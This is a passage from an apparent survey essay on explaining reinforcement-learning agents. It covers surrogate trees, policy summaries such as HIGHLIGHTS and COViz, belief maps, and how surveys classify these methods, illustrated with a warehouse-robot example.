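where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.5 and standing still, the formula gives −0.64, a push to the left. At the same place but moving right at 0.04, it gives +0.95, a push to the right. So the car first backs up the left slope and then uses its momentum. Near the goal the function is simply F = 1, full power to the right. Anyone with a calculator can check what this policy does. The same cannot be said of the walker's surrogate, with more than a hundred functions of 24 variables each.

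The critic is an imperfect guide to where the surrogate needs more detail, because a low value may only mean that the agent is in a bad situation, whatever it does. More importantly, Deproost and colleagues report returns showing that the surrogates drive and land about as well as the network, but they don't report how closely the surrogates reproduce its actions. The surrogates may therefore behave differently from the network.

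### A surrogate with 98% fidelity

Suppose an engineer limits the warehouse robot's surrogate to one test to keep it simple. The best surrogate is then "charge if the battery is low, otherwise deliver".

| Battery | Aisle | Robot | Surrogate | Share of time | Q-value gap | Share of VIPER's training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | Charge | Charge | 33% | 6 | 47% |
| Low | Blocked | Charge | Charge | 5% | 8 | 9% |
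| High | Clear | Deliver | Deliver | 60% | 3 | 43% |
| High | Blocked | Charge | **Deliver** | 2% | 2 | 1% |

The surrogate's fidelity is 98% when the engineer tests it on a log of the robot's work and 75% when the engineer tests each state once. The first figure is the chance that the surrogate matches the robot at a random moment of an ordinary day, and the second is the share of states in which the two match. The first figure would fall if blocked aisles became more common, even if neither the robot nor the surrogate changed.

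VIPER's weights make the problem slightly worse. The last column shows the training set in the first round, when the states come from running the robot's own policy. If the robot has a high battery and faces a blocked aisle, it loses only 2 points by delivering, so the weighting cuts that state's share of the data from 2% to about 1%. This is sensible if the tree is going to replace the network, because the mistake is rare and loses few points, but it doesn't help a manager who wants to know what happens when somebody leaves a pallet in the aisle.

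For this robot, adding a second test to the tree, on the aisle, would bring fidelity to 100%. But a tree that matches a large network everywhere may be far too big to read, so some disagreement usually remains. Where they disagree then matters as much as how often. Reporting that the tree matches the robot 98% of the time, and that every mismatch found involved a blocked aisle, is much more useful than reporting the percentage alone.

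### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that surrogates are the wrong solution. A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so if the black box is still needed, the surrogate must be wrong in some cases. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has no reason to trust any of its explanations.

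Rudin also argues that even a surrogate with very high fidelity may rely on different features from the model it imitates. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. For such cases, Rudin prefers the term "summaries of predictions" to "explanation".

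VIPER's decision tree for Pong matched the score of the network it imitated, but it computed its actions from different inputs. The network's input was the screen image, whereas the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle.

Rudin wrote about classifiers in courts and hospitals, but the first argument also applies to agents. A tree with two tests copies the warehouse robot's network perfectly, so the company might as well run the tree and delete the network. Rudin also recommends building readable models from the start, and calls it a myth that they are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data has meaningful features. For agents, the loss in performance varies a great deal from task to task.

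### Policies that people can read directly

Learning a tree by trial and error, without a network to imitate, is difficult. Bastani and colleagues tried a version of an older method, fitted Q iteration, that retrains a tree policy after every step. After 200,000 practice runs, it reached a reward of 104 out of 200 on the cart-pole task, where VIPER reached the maximum. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* describes another family of methods, beginning with UTree in the 1990s, that grow a tree while the agent trains. These methods require special forms of policy or Q-value, so they cannot use neural networks.

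Short programs and formulas are an alternative to trees. Hein, Udluft and Runkler, cited by Topin and Veloso, use a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines its best candidates, to find policies small enough to read. Verma and colleagues search for programs that imitate a network. According to Bastani and colleagues, however, ordinary networks outperformed these programs even at balancing a pole.

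Many researchers therefore train a network first, distil it into a readable policy, and then discard the network. (Surveys disagree about whether such a tree is a surrogate or is interpretable by design.) Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points at which a tree gives its answer. These are some of their results:

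| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pole and cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree did better than the network at landing, perhaps because the network had overfitted its training experience. On the two hardest tasks, the trees lost around half of the reward. Ringer and Tokic attribute this loss to the limit on tree size. The half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues, which kept 96% of its network's reward with nearly 10,000 nodes, supports this explanation. But that network was much worse at running, so it may have been easier to copy, and a tree of that size is hardly readable.

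Kohler and colleagues found no type of policy that was best on every task. Small neural networks tended to earn the most reward on simple control tasks, while trees tended to do best on Atari games when the input was a list of objects instead of pixels.

Kohler and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "readable" that closely match outcome and model explanation: how easily a person can work out the action in a given state, and how easily a person can read the whole policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves gives any single action after ten tests, but someone who wants the whole policy has to read 1,024 rules. Such a tree provides good outcome explanations but a poor model explanation. They measure the first kind of readability by the time a computer takes to calculate one action and the second by the length of the policy written as a plain program, so neither measure tests human understanding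 directly.

Ringer and Tokic try to shorten trees by removing the branches that the agent uses least. After each cut they run the policy again, and they undo the cut if the reward drops too far. In one version of the lunar lander task, a tree with 1,024 leaves got an average reward of 237 and a pruned one with 32 leaves got 206, although rewards varied widely from run to run.

On the warehouse robot's tree, this procedure would probably start with the branch for a high battery and a blocked aisle, which the robot uses 2% of the time. The result would be the same one-test rule as before, "charge if the battery is low, otherwise deliver". This rule was wrong about the blocked aisle when it was a surrogate for the old policy. Now that it is the robot's policy, it is correct by definition, because the robot delivers in that state too. But the robot loses about 2 points each time it does so, and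 the company has to decide whether a simpler rule is worth that loss.

### Auditing an agent that someone else built

An inspector who has to approve a company's driving agent can't choose to run a surrogate instead, because the company will run its own network whatever the inspector prefers. Even a perfect surrogate would not make that network unnecessary, but it would be the best possible result of the inspection.

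Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed this use of surrogates for proprietary risk-scoring programs, including COMPAS, in *Distill-and-Compare*. They train one readable model to imitate the program's scores and a second to predict what happened to the people scored. Differences between the two models suggest where the program's scores depart from the real outcomes. They also devised a statistical test for missing features, which indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one key feature that COMPAS uses. This partly confirms Rudin's warning, since no surrogate fitted to those data could have shown everything COMPAS takes into account.

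How much explanations help an auditor depends partly on who produces them. Yadav (2022) finds in *XAudit* that explanations can greatly reduce how many queries an auditor must make to a model in the average case, but not in the worst case. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company with something to hide can choose among many local explanations of the same decision, and that auditors would usually do better to test the decisions themselves. This objection is weaker when the auditor fits a surrogate to the agent's recorded behaviour, because the company doesn't choose the surrogate.

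*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin more generally. It argues that researchers should keep using post-hoc explanations but state their limits and test them empirically, much as scientists do with fallible human judgement. For an agent, an inspector can use the surrogate to find suspicious states and then run the agent itself in those states. In the simplified Pong game, running the network would have shown that it did not share the tree's flaw.

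### Showing people the important moments

A policy summary avoids the problem of fitting a surrogate by showing the agent's real behaviour. The difficulty is choosing what to show, since most of what an agent does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose states by their importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state is important if its worst action has a much lower Q-value than its best one. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this difference equals VIPER's weight for the state.

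The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips, each showing an important state and the moments before and after it. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, the new clip replaces the old one. Since the most important states may all look alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

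The robot's states have importance scores of 6 (low battery, clear aisle), 8 (low, blocked), 3 (high, clear) and 2 (high, blocked). A two-state summary would show the low-battery states, and the robot charges in both. A viewer might conclude that it always charges, although it spends 60% of its time in the state where it delivers. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV wouldn't necessarily correct this. Once both low-battery states are in the summary, it would compare "high, clear" with its nearest match, "low, clear", and reject it because 3 is lower than 6. The context in each clip would help more, because a clip of the robot charging would probably continue into a delivery. The viewer could easily miss the state with a high battery and a blocked aisle, since it is both the rarest and the least important.

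Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched five-clip summaries of two agents at a time and chose the agent they wanted to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The clips from the start of play misled participants in one comparison, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

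In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people choose between the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. People's confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realize how much it leaves out.

Picking the better player is also easier than knowing how it plays. These experiments show that the clips reveal skill, but participants did not have to predict actions in new states, which is the test that follows from the work of Lage and colleagues. The method can also fail at comparing skill. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states that both rate as important, so their summaries look similar even if one agent is far better overall. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline for a method that summarizes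 policies in text.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a slightly different measure. They call a state *critical* if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. With only two actions, as for the robot, this is half of the importance score and gives the same ranking. With more actions the two can diverge. If nine actions are worth 10 and one is worth 0, the importance is 10, but the best action beats the average by only 1, because almost any choice is fine. A second definition, for agents without Q-values, counts a state as critical if the policy has low entropy there, meaning that it strongly prefers one or a few actions.

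In their main study, 60 people judged two policies for steering a car on a simulated motorway. The policies crashed about equally often, but one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw ten random states, and a third watched one minute of driving. The researchers then asked how likely people were to take over the steering in various situations. Only the group that had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy.

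Both measures rely on the agent's estimates, so they miss any state that the agent wrongly rates as harmless. Huang and colleagues hope that people will notice the gap. If a car's critical states include no red light, for example, a passenger should suspect that the car has not learned to stop at one. In an earlier study with 72 people, they made sets of critical states for Pong, some with deliberate errors. People trusted the policy much less when a set showed it making a wrong move. When a critical state was missing, they trusted the policy about as much as when the set was complete.

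## Explanations that are neither of one action nor of the whole policy

"It charges now so that it can deliver later" is a natural way to explain why the warehouse robot went to the charger. People often explain each other's actions by their intentions in this way. Yau and colleagues cite Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. The explanation of the robot is about one action, like an outcome explanation, but it also predicts deliveries, and nobody can check that prediction against the robot's policy alone.

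Suppose a charging session fills the battery nine times out of ten. If the aisle stays clear, there is a 90% chance that the robot's next decision after charging will be to deliver. Now suppose the charger wears out and works only one time in ten. The policy is unchanged, but the chance that the robot's next decision will be to deliver falls to 10%. A manager who knew the whole policy could not tell from it which charger the warehouse had.

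The words "so that" may also refer to a purpose, whether or not the robot achieves it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an outcome of an agent's action as intended if some other action would be at least as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If delivering were certain to leave the robot with a full battery, it would be at least as good as charging, so the robot intends the full battery when it charges. Charging also warms the charger, but the warmth is a side effect, because delivering would be no better if it were guaranteed to warm the charger too. The definition also counts steps that are useful for a final goal as intended, which fits a robot that fills its battery to make later deliveries. A robot trained with a good charger could still have this purpose after the charger wore out.

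### Two futures compared

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, explain an agent by comparing its future with one that a user suggests. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method answers in four steps:

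1. It gives the suggested actions a bonus, learns a set of values Q_I from these bonuses, and adds them to the agent's own Q-values: Q_f = Q + Q_I. Acting on Q_f gives the "foil" policy.
2. It simulates the agent's policy and the foil policy for a fixed number of steps from the same state, taking the most probable transition each time.
3. It translates both simulations into concepts such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap", using classifiers trained for this purpose.
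4. It reports the consequences that only the agent's own future contains or, in a fuller version, the differences on both sides.

The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the state the user asked about. Its weight is exp(−d²/σ²), the same formula as in LIME, so σ sets how far the suggestion reaches. At a distance of σ the bonus has 37% of its full size, and at 3σ it is almost zero, so the foil policy returns to the agent's usual behaviour. (As printed, the formula for the bonus subtracts the reward of the agent's own action from that of the suggested one. This would make a less rewarding suggestion even less attractive, so the subtraction should presumably be reversed.) Van der Waa and colleagues prefer a bonus to forcing the suggested actions because the agent can still depart from the suggestion when doing so brings more reward in the long run.

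Following only the most probable transition can hide the reason for an action. In the earlier example, the robot had a 40% risk of running flat if it delivered with a low battery. The most probable future after delivering is therefore a safe delivery, and the comparison would give the worker no good reason for charging. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead keep all the paths and their probabilities, which would reveal the risk.

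In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the more helpful one. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy over explanations of its next action, and explanations with a lot of information over those with little. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The survey also measured only preferences, not whether the explanations helped people predict the agent better.

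Vouros reasonably classifies this method as policy explanation, since users can ask about a whole strategy and a larger σ extends their suggestion to more states. But both simulations start from the state in the question, and the differences between them may change if they start elsewhere. The result is therefore an outcome explanation by the test of changing the starting state, and the outcome is a sequence of actions.

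### Best, worst and most probable futures

Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), show three futures from the current state: the most probable, the best for the agent and the worst. The agent follows its own policy in all three, and only the environment's responses differ.

For the robot, suppose again that charging works nine times out of ten, and that a delivery drains the battery 57% of the time. With a low battery and an aisle that stays clear, its next three decisions have four possible courses:

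| Next three decisions | Probability | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, deliver, charge | 51% | Most probable |
| Charge, deliver, deliver | 39% | Best |
| Charge, charge, deliver | 9% | |
| Charge, charge, charge | 1% | Worst |

This ranking uses the total reward, whereas Saulières and colleagues by default count only the reward of the last step. They also let the user exclude unlikely events by setting a minimum for how probable a transition must be relative to the most likely one. A failed charge is one ninth as probable as a successful one, so a minimum of one fifth would hide failed charges from the engineer and make "charge, deliver, charge" both the worst case and the most probable one.

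Saulières and colleagues prove that finding the exact best and worst scenarios is computationally hard for larger problems, so they approximate them by treating the environment as a second agent. A hostile environment learns to choose the transitions that hurt the agent most, and a favourable one those that help it most. After this training, producing a scenario takes time proportional to its length.

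They tested the scenarios on a slippery frozen lake, where an agent must reach a goal without sliding into a hole, and on four drones in a windy area with trees. The score of a worst-case scenario is the share of 10,000 random scenarios that are no worse for the agent, and the score of a best-case scenario is the share that are no better. On a lake of 16 squares, both scores were 1. On a lake of 64 squares, they averaged about 0.83 over 20 starting states, and for the drones they were above 0.9. The lower scores on the larger lake came partly from places the agent rarely visited in training.

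Each explanation depends on a starting state, which makes it an outcome explanation. But Saulières and colleagues also draw conclusions about whole policies. On a lake where a careful agent could avoid every hole, the hostile environment never pushed the agent into one and so learned nothing. They take this as strong evidence of a good policy. The evidence is weaker when nobody knows in advance that the agent is safe, because a hostile environment may also fail because it learned badly, as sometimes happened on the larger lake.

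### What follows an action

A user may want to see what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which shows this on video. At each state in a simulation, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once and then follow its policy for a few more steps, seven in the user studies. It then returns to the original state and continues with the agent's preferred action. The clip shows both futures, with a red rectangle marking where the agent would have been.

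COViz can also choose which states to show. It ranks them by

|V(end of the chosen future) − V(end of the alternative future)|

A large difference in the expected return, V, means that the alternative action would have left the agent much better or worse off.

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz with three agents that drove on a simulated motorway. Each agent earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four situations per agent and judged which of two behaviours it prioritised. In the first study, with 115 people after exclusions, separate groups saw COViz clips, charts from reward decomposition, both, or only ordinary clips. In the second, 49 people each tried COViz clips, the charts, and the two combined.

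| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

Participants did significantly better with the combination than with either method alone in both studies, while the difference between COViz and reward decomposition was not significant. The sample question has two possible answers, so guessing should give about 50%. Only the combination beat that, although Amitai and colleagues describe each method alone as better than guessing. Participants' preferences did not match their performance, as 57% in the second study ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last.

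COViz changes only one action, which can be a weakness. On a motorway, a car that drifts into the wrong lane can return at once, so the two futures look almost the same. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a series of alternative actions. COViz suits the robot's case better, because a robot with a flat battery cannot go back.

A single COViz clip is an outcome explanation because it contrasts two actions in one state. Four clips chosen for their importance form a policy summary, which people can use as a model explanation. The participants had to work out the agent's preferences, so for them the clips were also evidence about its objectives.

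The two meanings of "outcome" add to the confusion. In the technical sense, an outcome is the agent's decision, and in the everyday sense, it is a consequence of that decision. Amitai and colleagues use the everyday sense when they write that local explanations typically do not portray the outcomes of an agent's choice. Read in the technical sense, this would mean that outcome explanations omit the decisions they explain. For the robot, COViz would explain the decision to charge by showing its consequences, a full battery and later deliveries.

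### The futures behind a Q-value

COViz and the two methods before it simulate what a trained agent would do. Yau and colleagues instead record, during training, the future that the agent's Q-values rely on. For each state s and action a, they keep a *belief map*, H(s, a). It is a table with one entry for every state-action pair, and each entry is the number of times the agent expects to reach that pair, with later visits counting for less. When Q-learning updates a Q-value, they update the map in the same way:

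H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the pair just visited and 0 everywhere else, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of each change. The ordinary Q-value update is the same, but with the reward r in place of 1(s, a) and Q in place of H.

This similarity makes it possible to prove that the maps match the Q-values. If the agent stores both in tables that start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action, then at every point in training

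Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, u] · r(x, u)

where the sum runs over all states x and actions u. Before training, both sides are zero. After that, multiplying each update of H by the rewards gives exactly the update of Q, so the two sides never come apart.

Suppose the robot loses 7 points each time it charges and gains 6 for each delivery, after the cost of its time. Its map for charging with a low battery and a clear aisle might contain 1.5 charging sessions and 2.25 deliveries, after discounting. The Q-value is then 1.5 × (−7) + 2.25 × 6 = 3, as in the robot's table. The phrase "so that it can deliver later" refers to these 2.25 deliveries. If the charger wears out and the robot has stopped learning, the map will still contain 2.25 deliveries, although a simulation of the new conditions would contain far fewer.

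Yau and colleagues saw a similar gap in a pole-balancing task. A simulation from a given starting point always gave the same future, but the agent's map covered a wide range of futures because the agent perceived its position only coarsely. They also subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. For a simulated taxi, this revealed two equally good routes in one state and showed that in another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

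The proof does not cover agents that use neural networks, whose maps and Q-values start from random numbers. Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative for these agents, but warn that the maps could mislead people about an agent's intention. The method works best for small problems and cannot be used on an agent that has already finished training.

A belief map contains what the agent expects, including side effects and risks, so "intended outcomes" is also too strong a name for its contents. A blackjack agent that decides to hit expects to go bust some of the time, so going bust appears in its map. By the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the agent does not intend to go bust, because sticking would not become more attractive if it were guaranteed to make the agent go bust too. People also have to look at the rewards to tell which of these outcomes the agent aims for.

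A map for one state and action is an outcome explanation, and Saulières and colleagues classify the method that way. But for an agent as small as the robot, the full set of maps could serve as the basis of a model explanation. The robot has eight state-action pairs, so it has eight maps with eight entries each. Together with the rewards, these 64 numbers determine all its Q-values and therefore its whole policy.

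### Teaching people what a robot wants

A passenger who knows that a self-driving car puts safety far above speed can guess what it will do on unfamiliar roads. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to teach people a car's reward function by showing them well-chosen examples of its driving. The reward was a weighted sum of five features, such as distance from another car and sharpness of turns. Seeing the car cut in front of another driver reveals much more about these weights than seeing it drive on an empty road.

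To choose examples, they modelled how a viewer learns. The viewer starts with many possible sets of weights, θ, and updates their probabilities after seeing the driving examples ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · P(ξ₂ | θ) · …

The algorithm picks the traffic situations that make the true weights most probable. If the viewer reasons perfectly, each example rules out all weights under which the exact path shown would not be the best. For such a viewer, one example was enough to rule out every wrong set of weights. Since people cannot reason so precisely, Huang and colleagues also tried models of less exact viewers. In the one that worked best, a viewer rejects a set of weights only if the best path under those weights looks clearly different from the path in the example.

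In the main study, 161 people saw examples chosen for one of these kinds of viewer. They then tried to recognize the car's driving among four options in each of six new situations. People who saw examples chosen for the best inexact viewer scored significantly better than those who saw the single example chosen for a perfect viewer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those who saw random situations (p = 0.23). The number of examples made almost no difference to the scores.

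Variety in the examples mattered much more. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen no merging at all. When Huang and colleagues chose examples that covered every strategy, these finally beat random ones, but the difference was significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049).

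Under Vouros's definitions, this is a model explanation, because the weights are the same in every state. However, Huang and colleagues assume that the car optimizes perfectly for these weights, which a trained agent may not do. Someone who knows that the warehouse robot gets 10 points for a parcel and loses 20 for a flat battery still has to work out the best policy, which depends on how fast the battery drains. Nobody can work out the exact weights from the policy either, because doubling all of them would not change any decision.

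The study also tested whether people could recognize the car's behaviour, not whether they knew its weights. Viewers who assume that a car always merges in front seem to be copying what they saw rather than reasoning about the car's goals, so the examples may have taught them part of the policy directly.

People can also try to infer an agent's goal, which applies to all its decisions, from explanations of single decisions. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. They were right 53% of the time with clips of similar decisions from the agent's past, 35% with written summaries of the rewards the agent expected at each future step, and 22.5% with SARFA's saliency maps, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

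### The data behind a value estimate

Hospitals cannot let an untested policy treat patients just to see how well it does. They can estimate its value from records of what doctors did, but a few odd records may distort the result. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find these records so that experts can check them. The influence of a recorded transition j is the change in the estimate when they remove it:

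I_j = v̂ without j − v̂

Here v̂ is the estimated value of the policy. They divide the size of this change by the size of v̂ to get the transition's influence, and flag any transition whose influence is above a threshold, 5% in their experiments. Suppose a warehouse has records of ten trips, nine worth 3 points and one worth 23. The average is 5, and without the 23-point trip it would be 3, so that trip has an influence of 40%.

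The calculation is harder for long sequences, because changing the value of one state changes the values of all the states that lead to it. Gottesman and colleagues derive formulas that give the exact influence without repeating the whole estimate for every record. The method can also show that the records are insufficient to evaluate the policy, which happens when an influential transition leads to a state for which they contain no example of what the policy would do next.

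The researchers applied the method to records of 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. It flagged six of the 6,863 transitions. In one, with an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure appeared to plunge, yet nobody gave treatment. A specialist saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a harmless dip. In another, the hospital had probably recorded the wrong time for a treatment. After the researchers corrected each problem, the method no longer flagged that transition.

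Vouros considers this closer to policy explanation than to outcome explanation, since v̂ is the value of a whole policy. Gottesman and colleagues also calculate each record's influence on the Q-value of a single state and action, which is closer to outcome explanation. But neither calculation explains how the policy chooses treatments. The policy came from a separate set of 346 patients, so deleting a record from the evaluation data changes the estimate but not the policy's choices. Gottesman and colleagues also used three other methods to estimate the value of a policy on simulated cancer patients. Each method gave a different list of influential records, so a record's influence depends on the estimation method as well as the data.

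Researchers could use an influence method to explain a policy by removing records from its training data, retraining it and comparing the two policies. This would be outcome explanation if they found the records that changed one action, or model explanation if they found those that changed the general rule.

### One class more, or one question more

Towers treats explanations of an agent's future as a separate type, and some surveys also add classes for cases like these. A class for the future would include the simulated futures, the COViz clips and the belief maps, but not the robot's reward weights or the influential hospital records, which fit the two original classes just as poorly.

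Lengthening a simulation does not gradually turn it into an explanation of the policy alone, because a longer simulation also contains more of the environment's responses. A scale from one action to the whole policy still has some appeal, since σ, simulation length, and Vouros's granularity and scale can all increase smoothly.

The better solution is to ask separately what an explanation is about. Each kind of subject can then have explanations that depend on a starting state and explanations that do not:

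| What is explained | From a particular state | For all states |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | It charged because its battery was low. | It delivers only when the battery is high and the aisle is clear. |
| Future behaviour | It will probably charge and then deliver. | It makes about three deliveries for every two charging sessions. |
| Objectives | Here, the risk of running flat outweighs the parcel. | A parcel is worth ten minutes of its time. |
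| Value estimate | One old trip accounts for most of the estimated value of charging here. | One old trip accounts for 40% of the policy's estimated value. |

Vouros's grid already separates the policy from the objectives, so this adds two rows to it. The test of changing the starting state still works in every row, and the original distinction is now the one between the columns. That distinction is incomplete on its own, because two explanations in the same column may need quite different evidence. An engineer can check the rule about when the robot delivers by running the policy in all four states. To check that the robot makes three deliveries for every two charging sessions, the engineer also has to know how well the charger works.

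## How surveys sort the field and where they disagree

Surveys of explanation methods have to assign every method to a category, including methods that fit badly. Saulières drew on twelve earlier surveys and found no agreement on which categories to use. Even surveys with nearly the same categories sometimes classify the same method differently.

### Eight ways to divide the field

Puiutta and Veith adopt the categories that researchers use for classifiers. They sort explanations by scope (local or global) and by timing (interpretable by design or post-hoc). Their "local" and "global" categories correspond to outcome and model explanation.

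Vouros sorts methods by the problem they solve, and he alone among these surveyors keeps the original terms.

Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain, which may be the policy, a particular sequence of states and actions, or a single action, and then by how they explain it. Explaining the policy corresponds to model explanation, and explaining a single action corresponds to outcome explanation. Inspection is not a top-level category. Vouros reviews LIME and SHAP under inspection, but Saulières classes them as ways to explain actions, and SHAP also as a way to explain a policy when applied to many states. Plots of a network's internal activity count as visual analysis of the policy.

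Saulières also summarizes two schemes that match the original division less closely. One, by Milani and colleagues (2024), has three categories. The first covers feature importance, meaning the features of a state that affected a decision. The second covers the experiences and the parts of the decision problem that led to the behaviour, and the third covers the agent's long-term behaviour. For example, the explanation that the warehouse robot charged to avoid the penalty for being stranded is about a single action, but it refers to part of the reward. On Saulières's description, it therefore seems to belong in the second category rather than the first.

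Dazeley and colleagues (2023) sort methods using a simplified version of a psychological theory of how people explain behaviour. In this version, an explanation concerns either the agent's perception or its choice of action. "It charged because its battery was low" is about perception, and "it charged because this lowered its risk of being stranded" is about the choice. This scheme therefore separates explanations that the original division groups together as outcome explanations.

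Bekkemoen instead sorts methods by the origin of the explanation, into agents that people can read directly, agents with a built-in means of explanation, and post-hoc explanations. This is practical for an engineer whose agent is already trained, because only the post-hoc methods are still available. Qing and colleagues (2022) sort methods by the part of the learning problem they explain: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.

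The broadest scheme covers planning and robotics as well as reinforcement learning. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, name three things that people may want explained:

- the sequence of decisions and whatever influenced it
- the algorithm that produced the decisions
- the environment in which the agent acts

For reinforcement learning, the surveys mention local and global decisions, but both belong to the sequence of decisions. Explaining the algorithm is different from model explanation. For the warehouse robot, explaining the algorithm would mean describing how Q-learning updates an estimate after each step, and the same description would apply to a robot that had learned to do the opposite in every state.

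Their third object, the environment, includes the agent's own model of the world and any mismatch between that model and reality. It therefore covers a case that Vouros's grid leaves out, in which a robot plans sensibly from a wrong estimate of how fast its battery drains.

| Survey | First division | Outcome and model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith (2020) | Scope and timing | Renamed "local" and "global" |
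| Qing and colleagues (2022) | Agent model, reward, state or task | Replaced |
| Vouros (2023) | Problem to be solved | Kept |
| Dazeley and colleagues (2023) | Perception or action | Replaced |
| Bekkemoen (2023) | Origin of the explanation | Replaced, with scope as a secondary label |
| Milani and colleagues (2024) | Feature importance, learning process and decision problem, or policy level | Partly kept under new names |
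| Saulières (2026) | Policy, sequence or action | Renamed, with sequences added |
| Baier and colleagues (2026) | Decision sequence, algorithm or environment | Kept at a lower level |

### What counts as explaining a policy

Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain sequences. The total for policies is high partly because the category is broad enough to include 49 works that make some part of the decision problem readable, such as the states, transitions or reward.

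One of these is a method by Goel and colleagues, tested on 59 Atari games, that learns to pick out moving objects on the screen. People can look at the outlines it finds. Saulières says this helps them understand the agent's policy, but in Baier and colleagues' scheme it would be closer to an explanation of the environment. The second classification seems more accurate, because knowing how an environment behaves doesn't tell someone how the agent chooses its actions. For example, someone who knows that a delivery drains a robot's battery 57% of the time still doesn't know when the robot delivers.

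Fourteen of the 49 works deal only with the reward function. Bewley and Lécué, for example, learn a reward function for a simulated four-wheeled vehicle that must reach a certain area without hitting obstacles. They represent the function as a tree in which each branching point tests a feature and each end point gives a reward. Vouros would presumably call this an explanation of the agent's objectives. Saulières has no such category, so the tree counts towards the 176.

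In the surveys they pooled, Rachum and colleagues found only 3 papers that explain objectives. That number might be higher if more surveys had a category for objectives. It would probably still be low, because half of the 14 reward papers were not mainly about explanation, as Saulières notes. These papers express the reward as a logical formula or a small state machine for other reasons, such as faster learning.

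### The same method in two places

Although their schemes differ, the surveys often agree on how to classify individual methods. Vouros classifies at least 23 of the methods that Saulières also covers as explaining either a whole policy (model explanation) or single responses (outcome explanation). If we match Saulières's "policy" category to model explanation and "action" to outcome explanation, the two surveys agree on 19 of the 23.

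The surveys disagree on four methods: the soft decision tree of Coppens and colleagues, the question-answering system of Hayes and Shah, the contrasted futures of van der Waa and colleagues, and Mott and colleagues' game-playing agent with a built-in attention mechanism. The table lists these four and six others for comparison. A dash means that Baier and colleagues either leave the method out or don't say whether it explains an action or a policy.

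| Method | Vouros | Saulières | Baier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft decision tree** | Outcome | Policy (surrogate) | – |
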